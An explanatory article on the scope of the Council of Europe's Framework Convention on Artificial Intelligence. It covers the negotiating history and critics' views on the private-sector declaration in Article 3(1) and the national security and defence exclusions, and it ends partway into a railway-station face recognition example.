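# Kristian Bartholin on the scope of the Council of Europe's AI convention: private companies and national security

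## Who Kristian Bartholin is and what the Convention says about its scope

Kristian Bartholin is a Danish lawyer and international civil servant. In 2022 he became secretary to the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), the group of government delegates that negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (no. 225 in the organisation's treaty series). The Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join it commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

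Much of the argument about the treaty concerns its scope. Governments accept the full set of duties for their own use of AI, but they may choose how to address its use by private companies. National security, defence and unreleased research fall largely or wholly outside the treaty. Critics call these loopholes. SecurityWeek's article *The AI Convention* says the treaty "suffers from the usual exclusions and exemptions necessary to satisfy multiple nations". People who negotiated it tend to agree with that description but don't see it as a flaw, because the treaty was meant to satisfy multiple nations. Bartholin has presented the Convention from inside the Council of Europe, and how much weight his account can carry depends on what his job was there.

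### A career in the secretariat

Bartholin took a law degree at the University of Copenhagen in 1996 and began his career in the Danish civil service, first at the Immigration Service and then in the ministries for the interior and for refugees, immigration and integration. From 2003 to 2007 he was on secondment to the European Commission. He then moved to the Council of Europe, where he worked for its anti-torture committee and its criminal law division. From 2012 to 2020 he was deputy head of the counter-terrorism division and co-secretary of the committee of states on counter-terrorism. These details come from an undated speaker's profile on the events site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The profile doesn't cover the period from 2020 to 2022. In 2022 he became head of the Council of Europe's Digital Development Unit and secretary to the CAI. Before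 AI, he had worked in asylum, criminal law and counter-terrorism, fields in which lawyers often argue about how far a state's security needs may limit individual rights.

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), and the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) set CDNET's mandate to the end of 2027. Bartholin does not seem to have moved to the new committee. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) for CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, names Albina Ovcearenco as the committee's secretary and does not list Bartholin among the staff of the unit he used to head. Matthias Kloth, head of the Digital Governance and Sport Department, spoke about the Convention for the Council of Europe (2026) at a roundtable of AI for Good, a United Nations forum. These sources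 do not show whether Bartholin has taken another post in the organisation or left it.

A committee secretary at the Council of Europe runs the office that serves the delegates. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on that first CDNET session illustrates the division of labour. The secretariat, which has no vote, explained the rules of procedure, reported on observer applications and wrote discussion papers. The delegates elected a chair, admitted the observers, set up working groups and instructed the secretariat to redraft a guidance document in line with their comments. When Türkiye objected to an organisation that campaigns against online hate, the committee closed the item, but the Netherlands had it reopened the next day. The states could not agree on what to do, so they deferred the matter to a written procedure.

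A secretary who drafts compromise texts and briefs the chair still has influence, and the CAI's secretariat held a view on the largest strategic question of the talks. Some delegations wanted a European convention built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, while others wanted a text that countries elsewhere could join. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the CAI during the negotiations, described this disagreement at a panel in June 2024. EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet governance, has a machine-made transcript of the panel, *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). Schneider favoured global reach because most AI systems come from outside the European Union, and he said the secretariat agreed. There were "hard fights" over the question, and critics in the media accused Schneider of being too inviting to non-European countries.

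Two heads of delegation on the same panel explained what negotiators gave up by making that choice. Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer who led Spain's delegation, had wanted a more ambitious treaty, with a specific bill of rights for AI. Several governments had no national AI law yet and did not want an international one to come first. By this account, they would accept only very general principles. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, saw the job of a non-European participant as keeping the text open to as many states as possible. Fairchild also recalled often arguing that the treaty did not need the EU AI Act (the Union's 2024 regulation on AI) as a precondition, which did not necessarily please the European Commission. Fairchild considered the outcome incomplete but better than no treaty.

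When Bartholin defends the treaty's scope, he is giving an official's account of an agreement negotiated by states. He was well placed to know why a clause reads as it does, but he was not independent of the result, and he had no power to decide what any state would accept or how it would later apply the text. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 article, Stoyanova also stresses that the Convention must be understood as a treaty that states negotiated within the Council of Europe, and that this setting affected how it covers both public authorities and private actors. The setting explains the Convention's terms, but whether it also excuses them may well differ from one exclusion to the next.

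### What he has said in public

Little of what Bartholin himself has said about the Convention is in print, and the traceable record consists mainly of conference panels. On 13 June 2024, a month after the treaty's adoption, he was listed for a 45-minute session on the AI norms under discussion at the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the OECD. On 15 May 2025 he was listed for another 45-minute session, on how governments can use powerful AI in policing and national security without undermining privacy, data protection and human rights. That topic is very close to the treaty's most disputed exclusion. The OECD profile comes from a third, undated speaking engagement. The records of all three events list him as a speaker but do not include what he said.

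He was apparently also in the room at the EuroDIG panel in Vilnius on 19 June 2024. Hernández Ramos thanked the secretariat, "with Christian, Badim and Luis", and Fairchild greeted a "Christian" in the audience. The spellings come from transcription software, but the names fit Bartholin and his colleagues Vadim Pak and Louise Riondel. The transcript has no remarks under his name.

The substance of the defence therefore comes largely from the two chairs, the national delegates, and the explanatory report, the official commentary published with the treaty. It would be a mistake to attribute their arguments to Bartholin, even where he probably agreed.

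### How a Council of Europe treaty binds

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are members. Its best-known achievement is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. That convention binds every member, and a court in Strasbourg enforces it.

The AI Convention is a weaker kind of instrument, with no court of its own. A Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of those that have joined, will monitor how they carry it out. Until that conference exists, the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) acts as the treaty's custodian. Like treaties generally, the Convention places duties on its parties, here states and the EU, so companies have no obligations under it. If a bank in a participating country uses AI to refuse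 loans, the Convention affects the bank only through the laws or other measures that country has adopted.

A framework convention gives the parties further freedom because it fixes general principles and leaves them to work out the detail. Fairchild told the EuroDIG audience that the treaty was like a requirement for each country to have a cat that catches mice, with the cat's colour and tail length left to the country. Schneider said the Convention contains obligations in the "what", with "quite an option in the how". This matters for the dispute over companies because states have latitude about means throughout the treaty, not just in how they deal with business. It also strengthens the objection. When Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding convention adds if states are rather free in how they implement it, Fairchild replied that one has to start somewhere and that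 later protocols could improve the text.

A government that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, and under general treaty law it should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It accepts the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed, and those duties begin only once the treaty is in force. Press coverage of the Convention often doesn't distinguish between these steps, so countries that have only signed appear to be bound by its duties.

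### From first draft to signature

A working group studied the question for a couple of years before the talks began. The CAI started work in 2022 on instructions from the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of the member states' foreign ministers. Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation, outlined the process in a personal capacity at a May 2025 session, as recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). A first "zero draft" came out in the summer of 2022 and the delegates finished in March 2024, which Finke estimated left about a year and a half of real negotiation. He asked listeners to judge the content with that in mind and acknowledged that the Convention is not perfect. The lack of time reasonably explains why the principles are abstract, but it explains the exclusions less well because they are deliberate choices.

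All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven non-members (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). Companies, civil society groups and academics attended as observers. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, announced on 15 March 2024 that the text was final, as Agence Europe reported. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 in Strasbourg, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius.

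### Article 3 in outline

The rules on scope are in Article 3. In the Council of Europe's text, the article begins by limiting the Convention to those activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that could harm the three values it protects: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its four paragraphs then work as follows:

- **Paragraph 1** requires each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and to address the risks from all other private actors in a way that it sets out in a declaration.
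- **Paragraph 2** allows a party not to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Paragraph 3** leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Paragraph 4** places national defence outside the Convention altogether.

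### Where the Convention stands

The Convention was not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) then listed signatures from 20 states and the EU, and one ratification.

Ten of the 21 signatories signed on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Montenegro followed in November 2024. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed during 2025. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026, with Albania the latest, on 15 June. The Council of Europe (2026) also gave a total of 21.

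Only the EU has ratified the Convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, where the Committee of Ministers was meeting, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Five signatories must ratify the Convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, at least three of them from member states. If the last of these came in December 2026, for example, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

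Only 19 of the 46 members could supply those three. Finke pointed out at the Digital Watch session that the EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, which will therefore not sign or ratify separately. Fifteen of the remaining 19 have signed, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

Until the threshold is met, the Convention binds nobody, including the EU, so nobody can yet check its rules on scope against a party's conduct. Some of the states whose participation shaped the compromise are also much closer to joining than others. The Council of Europe's list for the April 2026 meeting had four people each from Canada and Japan but only one from the United States, an economic assistant from its observer office. This is weak evidence of US intentions, but it hardly suggests that the United States will ratify soon. According to the Council of Europe's draft report, Moldova, Canada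 and Israel said at the meeting that they were working to speed up their ratifications. Of the three, only Moldova would count towards the required number of member states.

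## Public authorities and private companies: the choice left to each state

Article 3(1) gives governments a fixed duty for their own use of AI and a looser one for its use by companies. Subparagraph (a) leaves each party no choice but to "apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf" (Council of Europe, 2024). Subparagraph (b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention".

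The party must then tell the Council of Europe's secretary general how it intends to meet the duty in (b). It can apply "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Whichever option it chooses, it may not use (b) to limit the international duties it already has on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It makes this declaration when it signs or deposits its ratification, and may amend the declaration at any time.

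Chapters II to VI contain nearly all of the treaty's substance. They cover the protection of human rights and elections, principles such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination, remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and risk assessment. A government that applies these chapters to companies takes on much the same duties for a bank's or supermarket's use of AI as for its own tax office's.

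Much business activity falls under (a) in any case. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) defines "public authority" broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities, and includes private persons while they exercise official powers. Companies that work under contract to a public authority count as acting on its behalf, and the report also mentions public procurement. The dispute is therefore about companies acting on their own behalf.

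### How the compromise came about

In 2021, before the treaty talks began, a preparatory committee consulted interested groups, who disagreed about whether to regulate the private sector directly. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute that draws on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) describes how this disagreement developed into two negotiating models, opt-in and opt-out. The opt-in model would leave companies out of the treaty unless a state chose to include them, while the opt-out model would include them unless a state chose to exempt them.

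The United States wanted opt-in, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this. American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public use of AI. Congress was still debating its approach, and the Biden administration had to rely on executive powers that applied to federal agencies but barely to private firms. Contractors were the one exception, because American policy already covered them. President Trump later rescinded the executive order on AI that contained this policy.

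The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the opt-out approach. It was writing duties for both public bodies and companies into the AI Act, and its officials thought a treaty that left out business would fail to control much of AI's effect on society. According to Hoxtell, they cared more about the message that companies too have responsibilities than about every state carrying them out in the same way. The Commission did not get opt-out, but it secured the duty to declare.

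This outcome suited both the United States and the EU. An opt-out would have required Washington to announce publicly that it was exempting American companies from a human rights treaty. Promising "other appropriate measures" is much easier. The EU gave up little at home, since the AI Act would bind companies there whatever the treaty required. The looser wording mainly disadvantages people in countries without such a law.

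Companies seem to have concluded early on that the convention would change little for them. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the firms that sent observers, but corporate attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the committee released a working draft in July 2023. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and firms in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Their expectations don't prove that the private-sector clause has no effect.

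### Whether to act, or only how

Hoxtell concludes that opt-in prevailed and at points describes private-sector uses as excluded from the treaty. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, written from early reports of the deal, similarly says that states may "pick and choose" whether to apply the provisions to companies. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society group that took part as an observer, instead reads the compromise as covering both sectors and leaving states to choose how they implement the obligations for private actors. The group had campaigned for equal treatment and had no obvious reason to make the result look better than it was.

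The words "shall address" in Article 3(1)(b) support Global Partners Digital on the narrow point, because a true opt-in model would let a state do nothing about companies. A party to this treaty that did nothing would breach it, and would breach it again by failing to make a declaration. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal for the EU to join, likewise describes parties as obliged to address private-sector risks.

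Hoxtell is right, however, about Chapters II to VI. They apply to independent companies only where a state chooses to apply them, not by default. Even the explanatory report refers to parties that "have chosen not to apply" the treaty's principles and obligations to such companies. So a party must act on private-sector risks, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's own standards when it does.

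How much this protects people depends on the minimum a government must do to comply. The Council of Europe's commentary says that acknowledging a risk is not enough and that a party must adopt or maintain appropriate measures. The same paragraph weakens this requirement considerably, because the measures need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. A minister's speech about the dangers of AI would not be enough, but a voluntary code for employers might be. The treaty has no test for whether such a code is still "appropriate" if hardly any employers sign it.

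Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under both (a) and (b). The parties are also to consult each other on the effects of any declaration. A government that relied on a code companies ignored would have to describe it to the other parties, who could ask questions and make recommendations but could not order a change. In practice, a reluctant government could do almost nothing, because it is free to choose its own measures.

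### The declarations so far

Three of the 21 signatories have made a scope declaration, according to the Dutch treaty database of Overheid.nl.

When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without attaching conditions or naming any law. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 almost phrase for phrase and names no measures.

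When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It will do this through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. This is the most informative of the three declarations because readers can look up the rules it refers to. It also means that the EU does not intend the treaty to add separate duties for companies.

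The remaining signatories have not broken any rule, since Article 3 lets them wait until they ratify to make a first declaration. None of the four governments that pressed for opt-in has yet said which route it will take. Bosnia and Herzegovina reached that deadline on 28 October 2026, when it became the second to ratify, after the EU, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Dutch database did not yet show this ratification. The Council of Europe's short notice does not mention a declaration, but such notices list only the treaties, not the statements attached to them.

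According to the explanatory report, the declarations are meant to provide legal certainty and transparency, but Ukraine's provides very little of either. An applicant, a company or another party can learn from it which option the government has chosen, but not what Ukraine will do. If other governments copy this wording, the concession the Commission won will be worth less than it appeared.

### One hiring tool, three users

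The explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. Suppose a tool scores job applications and discards the lowest-ranked, and a rejected applicant suspects that it marks down people who took time off to raise children. Suppose also that the Convention is in force and the country has joined it.

If a ministry runs the tool, subparagraph (a) applies whatever the country has declared. The state must have measures against discrimination and for assessing the tool's risks. Where the tool could significantly affect human rights, someone must document how it works and is used, and the applicant must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty limits these duties. For example, it requires remedies only so far as the state's other international obligations do, and it requires informing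 the people affected only "where appropriate and applicable".

If the ministry hires a recruitment firm to draw up its shortlist with the same tool, subparagraph (a) still applies, because the firm is acting on the ministry's behalf. But when the firm uses the tool to choose its own accountants, it is acting for itself and falls under subparagraph (b).

A supermarket chain that buys the tool is under (b) from the start, and here the declaration matters:

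- Under a declaration like Norway's, the state owes the applicant much the same protection as if the ministry had turned the person down.
- Under the EU's declaration, protection comes through the AI Act, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, they place duties on the supplier of the tool and on the employer that uses it.
- Under a declaration like Ukraine's, the state must do something about the risk, but the applicant cannot point to the treaty's list of safeguards. Existing law on discrimination or data protection might count as the measure, and so might official guidance or a voluntary code.

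The applicant in the last case may still be well protected. A country with strong equality law and an active labour inspectorate could protect the applicant better than one that has accepted Chapters II to VI but enforces them badly. However, the applicant loses an international standard for judging the national rules.

### The case for a wide membership

Bartholin is not on record defending this bargain. The people around him defended it mainly on the grounds that it could bring in more countries. Schneider, who, like the secretariat, wanted the convention to have global reach, is quoted by Hoxtell as saying that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible", so that possible signatories could fit them to their own legal systems. Fairchild, representing Canada, made the same argument.

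Many European governments agreed. Hoxtell names Germany, France and Spain among the EU members that cared more about broad participation than about an ambitious text. The shortage of time that Finke cited may explain why "other appropriate measures" is undefined, but states were given the choice because of what the United States was willing to sign.

The argument assumes that a strict rule on companies would have kept important states out, and that having those states inside is worth a weaker rule. The evidence for the first claim is good, since American negotiators told their counterparts as much. The second is harder to establish. According to a speech from its business and human rights forum that the Council of Europe (2025) published, 16 states and the EU had signed by October 2025, which the speech called an endorsement by more than 40 countries, including the whole G7. But a signature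 alone does not bind a state, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. The country for which the negotiators softened the clause may therefore never be bound by it.

Wide membership could still be useful without the United States. Uruguay has signed, and Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana, South Korea and others have shown interest in becoming observers. A panellist in *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), a session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, argued that a common baseline would help well beyond the richer countries and pointed to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a model of cooperation. Hoxtell cites Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's director for human rights, for the view that the cybercrime treaty has lasted because it rests on rights and principles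 rather than on particular technologies.

The cybercrime convention opened for signature in 2001 and is still gaining parties. Council of Europe records show that Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026 and Kazakhstan in October. The convention's success is a good argument for wording that does not depend on the technology of the day. But it does little to justify letting each state decide whether the AI convention's main standards apply to companies, because the cybercrime convention requires its parties to criminalise a list of acts, whoever commits them.

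### What the critics object to

Civil society groups opposed the compromise. In an open letter of March 2024, which Hoxtell quotes, they argued that most of the danger to human rights, democracy and the rule of law comes from how private companies design and use AI. If so, a treaty that is stricter with governments than with companies has the wrong priorities.

The word "most" is hard to verify. The explanatory report's list of sensitive uses includes credit scoring and targeted advertising, which are largely commercial, but also welfare benefits, criminal justice, asylum and policing, where the state usually decides. Subparagraph (a) also covers some of what private firms do, through contracts with public bodies. But the groups need only show that private firms create serious risks, and the drafters evidently accepted this, or they would not have written (b).

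The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments, shared the concern. It had always held that a binding treaty on AI should include private actors. It warmly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the advocacy group CAIDP. CAIDP saw this as a potentially significant loophole.

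In an October 2025 speech, the Council of Europe presented states as the primary duty-bearers under international treaties. This is legally correct and explains why the Convention places no duties directly on companies, but not why a state's duty to control companies should be looser than its duty to control its own agencies. The negotiators could have required every party to apply Chapters II to VI to business, as Norway has volunteered to do, and the Convention would still have bound only states.

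The critics' strongest objection is that "other appropriate measures" is vague. According to the commentary, the duty is binding even though the measures may vary, and the drafters expect governments that choose not to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies to develop their approach as their regulation of business evolves. But Article 3 does not require them to do so. Because a party may amend its declaration at any time, a later government could move from Norway's position to Ukraine's as easily as from Ukraine's to Norway's.

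This choice leads to unequal protection between countries, which the defenders hardly deny. Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiation documents and finds that the drafting lowered the concrete level of protection, including by tying a state's duties to the level of risk. That fits Hernández Ramos's account of the talks. Fairchild's answer that later protocols could improve the text applies here too.

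The differences will probably be smaller inside Europe than outside it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can be responsible for failing to protect people from private abuse, and Article 3 forbids parties to use the AI treaty as an excuse for doing less. Canada, Japan and the United States have their own human rights duties but are not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. The compromise was largely meant to bring these countries in, and a loose declaration would leave the most to national law there.

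## The exclusions for national security and defence

Article 3 at least requires governments to take some action on private companies, but it lets them choose not to apply the Convention to national security and defence, even when their own agencies use AI.

The Council of Europe's AI convention treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this ...".

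Article 3(2) lets a state choose whether to apply the whole Convention to its intelligence service, and Article 22 confirms that parties may protect people more widely than the treaty requires. Article 3(4) does not give states that choice for their armies. A government may hold its army to the same standards, but only under its own law.

The Convention defines neither "national security" nor "national defence", so each government initially decides what they cover. A party must declare how it will deal with companies, but it need not announce that it is relying on Article 3(2). Its periodic reports to the other parties cover what it has done to carry out Article 3(1), and no provision requires it to list the programmes it has left out.

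According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the security exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. A dual-use system is still covered by the Convention for uses unrelated to national security. Regular police work, including work against threats to public security, is also covered unless national security interests are at stake. However, the exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as a spy agency.

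### How the sides changed places

In the dispute over companies, the European Commission wanted a treaty with a wide scope and the United States wanted a narrow one. According to Hoxtell's reconstruction from interviews, their positions were reversed on national security.

The Commission's position followed from the EU AI Act. Its 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states argued that the Act had to exclude all security, intelligence and defence uses, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. While that dispute continued, the Commission did not know how far its mandate in Strasbourg extended. The final Act excluded military, defence and national security purposes, and the member states then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Convention.

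American officials wanted the convention to cover national security. Any government might one day apply to join, and they reasoned that covering it would keep out a country with a poor human rights record, such as China, if that country refused to accept limits on its security uses of AI. They also thought that a treaty meant to set a global standard should not let states that respect human rights make exceptions for themselves. In the end they accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position.

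This history is hard to check because the negotiations were confidential. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents and learned in April 2025 that neither they nor the positions of individual states they contained were public. Other sources support Hoxtell on the Commission's role. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the exclusions to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, also report that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion. The evidence for the American position is thinner. It comes from two of Hoxtell's interviews and does not show how strict a set of rules the United States had in mind.

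The EU had a real legal difficulty because it joins the Convention on behalf of 27 countries but has no authority over their intelligence services, so it could not commit to how those services would use AI. That difficulty doesn't explain why Article 3(2) also exempts the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan from such commitments, since they have full control of their own security policy. Hoxtell does not name the "other states" that refused to change their position, so it is unclear how many governments were using the Commission's problem as an excuse.

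### What campaigners asked for and what they got

On 5 September 2023, before a drafting session, civil society groups urged the negotiators not to weaken the treaty through references to national security. They warned that an exemption could help authoritarian governments, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Unusually, the groups and the American officials shared a concern on this subject.

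The fullest statement of their case is CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. CINGO, the Conference of INGOs, represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. CINGO offered the negotiators two options. They could leave national security out of the text and let national courts weigh it against human rights in each case, or they could mention it only as a legitimate ground for restricting rights, provided that the restriction was clearly established by law and was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which spoke for CINGO in the committee, lists Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and four other observers among the paper's endorsers.

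Leaving national security out of the text would have been the more radical option, because Article 3(1)(a) covers public authorities in general and, without an exclusion, would have covered intelligence services too. But this option would have relied on national courts, which may be reluctant to question a government's claims about security. The necessity test would have given those courts a standard to apply. However, CINGO framed it as a limit on "the rights outlined in the Framework Convention", and the final text mostly sets out principles and duties for states rather than rights that individuals can claim.

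The negotiators took neither option. By Hoxtell's account, campaigners did win the second half of Article 3(2), which refers to human rights law and democratic institutions. Its legal effect depends on what "with the understanding that" means. If the phrase sets a condition, the exclusion does not cover a surveillance programme that violates human rights law, and the Convention applies to it. If the phrase only records what the parties expect of each other, the programme is still unlawful under other treaties but does not breach the Convention.

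The explanatory report's statement that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law gives some support to the stronger reading. But the drafters did not write "on condition that", though they could have. No court can settle the question, so the parties can only recommend an interpretation to each other.

### Whether human rights law fills the gap

Bartholin has left no traceable public statement on either exclusion, though his earlier work on counter-terrorism would have made him well placed to defend them. His former colleague Jan Kleijssen, once the Council of Europe's director for information society and action against crime, had pushed for a stronger treaty, particularly on national security and the private sector. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) quotes him as saying that the draft fell short of the high expectations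 raised by the preparatory committee.

The official defence of the exclusion, given in the explanatory report, is that many human rights treaties already cover national security, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. Where the state's treaty obligations require it, the measure must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Under Article 21, nothing in the AI Convention limits existing rights. On this view, a state that uses Article 3(2) to exempt an activity from the AI Convention must still comply with human rights law.

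This is a good but incomplete answer for the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict privacy, expression and assembly for the sake of national security, but the Strasbourg court can review whether a restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The court gives national authorities some leeway, known as the margin of appreciation. CINGO cites a 1976 judgment, *Handyside v. United Kingdom*, to show that this leeway is not a blanket exception. Babická and Giacomin are more cautious, noting that the court has been inconsistent in how much leeway it allows when governments invoke national security, especially against terrorism.

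The answer is much weaker for Canada, Japan and the United States, which are not subject to that court. All three have joined the United Nations covenant, which also limits what states may do in the name of security. But the committee that monitors the covenant cannot issue binding judgments, and of the three countries, only Canada lets individuals complain to it. People under surveillance in these countries therefore depend mostly on national courts and laws.

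CINGO had anticipated this problem, arguing that the standards of the European Convention would not bind non-European parties unless the negotiators wrote them into the AI treaty. Article 3(2) refers instead to "applicable" international law, which means the law that already binds each state, so it gives non-European parties no new test to meet.

Even within Europe, the reply leaves out what the Convention was supposed to add. Both sides agree that the treaty creates no new human rights and only helps states apply existing ones to AI. A defender of the national security exclusion can conclude that it takes no right away. But CINGO argued in its submission to the Parliamentary Assembly that if the treaty only adapts existing duties, and those duties already cover national security, there is no reason to exclude it.

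CINGO has the stronger argument, because the Convention's practical value lies in its procedures, mainly the assessment of risks before a system causes harm. A court usually reviews surveillance only after someone has learned of it and brought a case. People rarely learn that an intelligence service has run their photographs through an AI system, so prior checks matter more here than in most fields. A state may have such checks in its own law, but under Article 3(2) the Convention does not require them.

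### How far "blanket exemption" is a fair description

Babická and Giacomin, then at the International Commission of Jurists, call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. They quote it as covering "all activities" related to "the protection of national interests". That is broader than the adopted text, which lacks the word "all" and refers to national security interests. The difference matters because a government could describe almost any economic or diplomatic aim as a national interest.

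ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) is closer to the treaty's text. ECNL objects that the treaty allows states to exclude all AI systems designed, developed or deployed to protect national security. States can indeed choose whether to use the exclusion, but "systems" is less accurate because the exclusion in Article 3(2) applies to activities. The same system can be outside the Convention in one use and inside it in another.

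The word "blanket" does fit in one important respect. If an activity is related to national security, a government can exempt it from every provision of the treaty without having to show, under the treaty, that this is necessary. The exemption extends even to provisions that would not harm its security work. For example, a spy agency could presumably keep internal records of how its software performs without revealing anything to its targets, but the exclusion covers that duty as well as the duty to inform people.

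The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) proposed that a party "may restrict the application" of the Convention if the activities are "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and comply with international law. This wording would have replaced "related to" with "necessary" and made compliance with international law an explicit condition rather than an understanding. It would also have brought defence under the same rule, so the Assembly asked for Article 3(4) to be deleted.

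Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic member who drafted the opinion, could have accepted a compromise on companies but not a full exemption for national security. She argued that the Council of Europe's competence in that area is not limited. As a precedent, she cited the protocol that updates the organisation's data protection convention. The protocol applies to data processing for national security but allows a number of exceptions. In March 2024, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights had recommended much the same approach, with any exemption being based on law, necessary and proportionate.

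The Assembly adopted its opinion on 18 April 2024, and a month later the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention with both exclusions unchanged. By then the delegations had closed the negotiations, and Ævarsdóttir herself thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on companies. Her proposal on security faced at least as much resistance. But the data protection protocol makes it hard to argue that a Council of Europe treaty must either cover national security without limits or exclude it completely.

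### Why defence has its own rule

The drafters took the wording of Article 3(4) from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which excludes matters of national defence from the organisation's scope. The defence exclusion therefore has a firmer legal basis than the national security exclusion, because the statute has no similar rule for national security.

Babická and Giacomin accept that the Council of Europe has no say over military spending, weapons, alliances or the conduct of operations, but they deny that this puts defence beyond human rights law. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some of their obligations in wartime, a rule that would be pointless if that convention did not apply then. The explanatory report supports the principle by noting that international law still covers the use of AI in defence.

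The disagreement is therefore about whether this treaty should have added anything for armed forces. One argument against doing so is that another forum already deals with the most dangerous uses. In 2023 the Assembly itself took the view that rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, should be made by the parties to the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But armies also use AI for work that has little to do with weapons, and Babická and Giacomin point out that military technology is often put to civilian use later. Article 3(4) excludes both the development of such a system for an army and the army's use of it. Once a civilian authority adopts the system, the Convention's ordinary rules apply to that use.

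### A face recognition system at a railway station

Suppose the Convention is in force in a country where cameras at the main railway station compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

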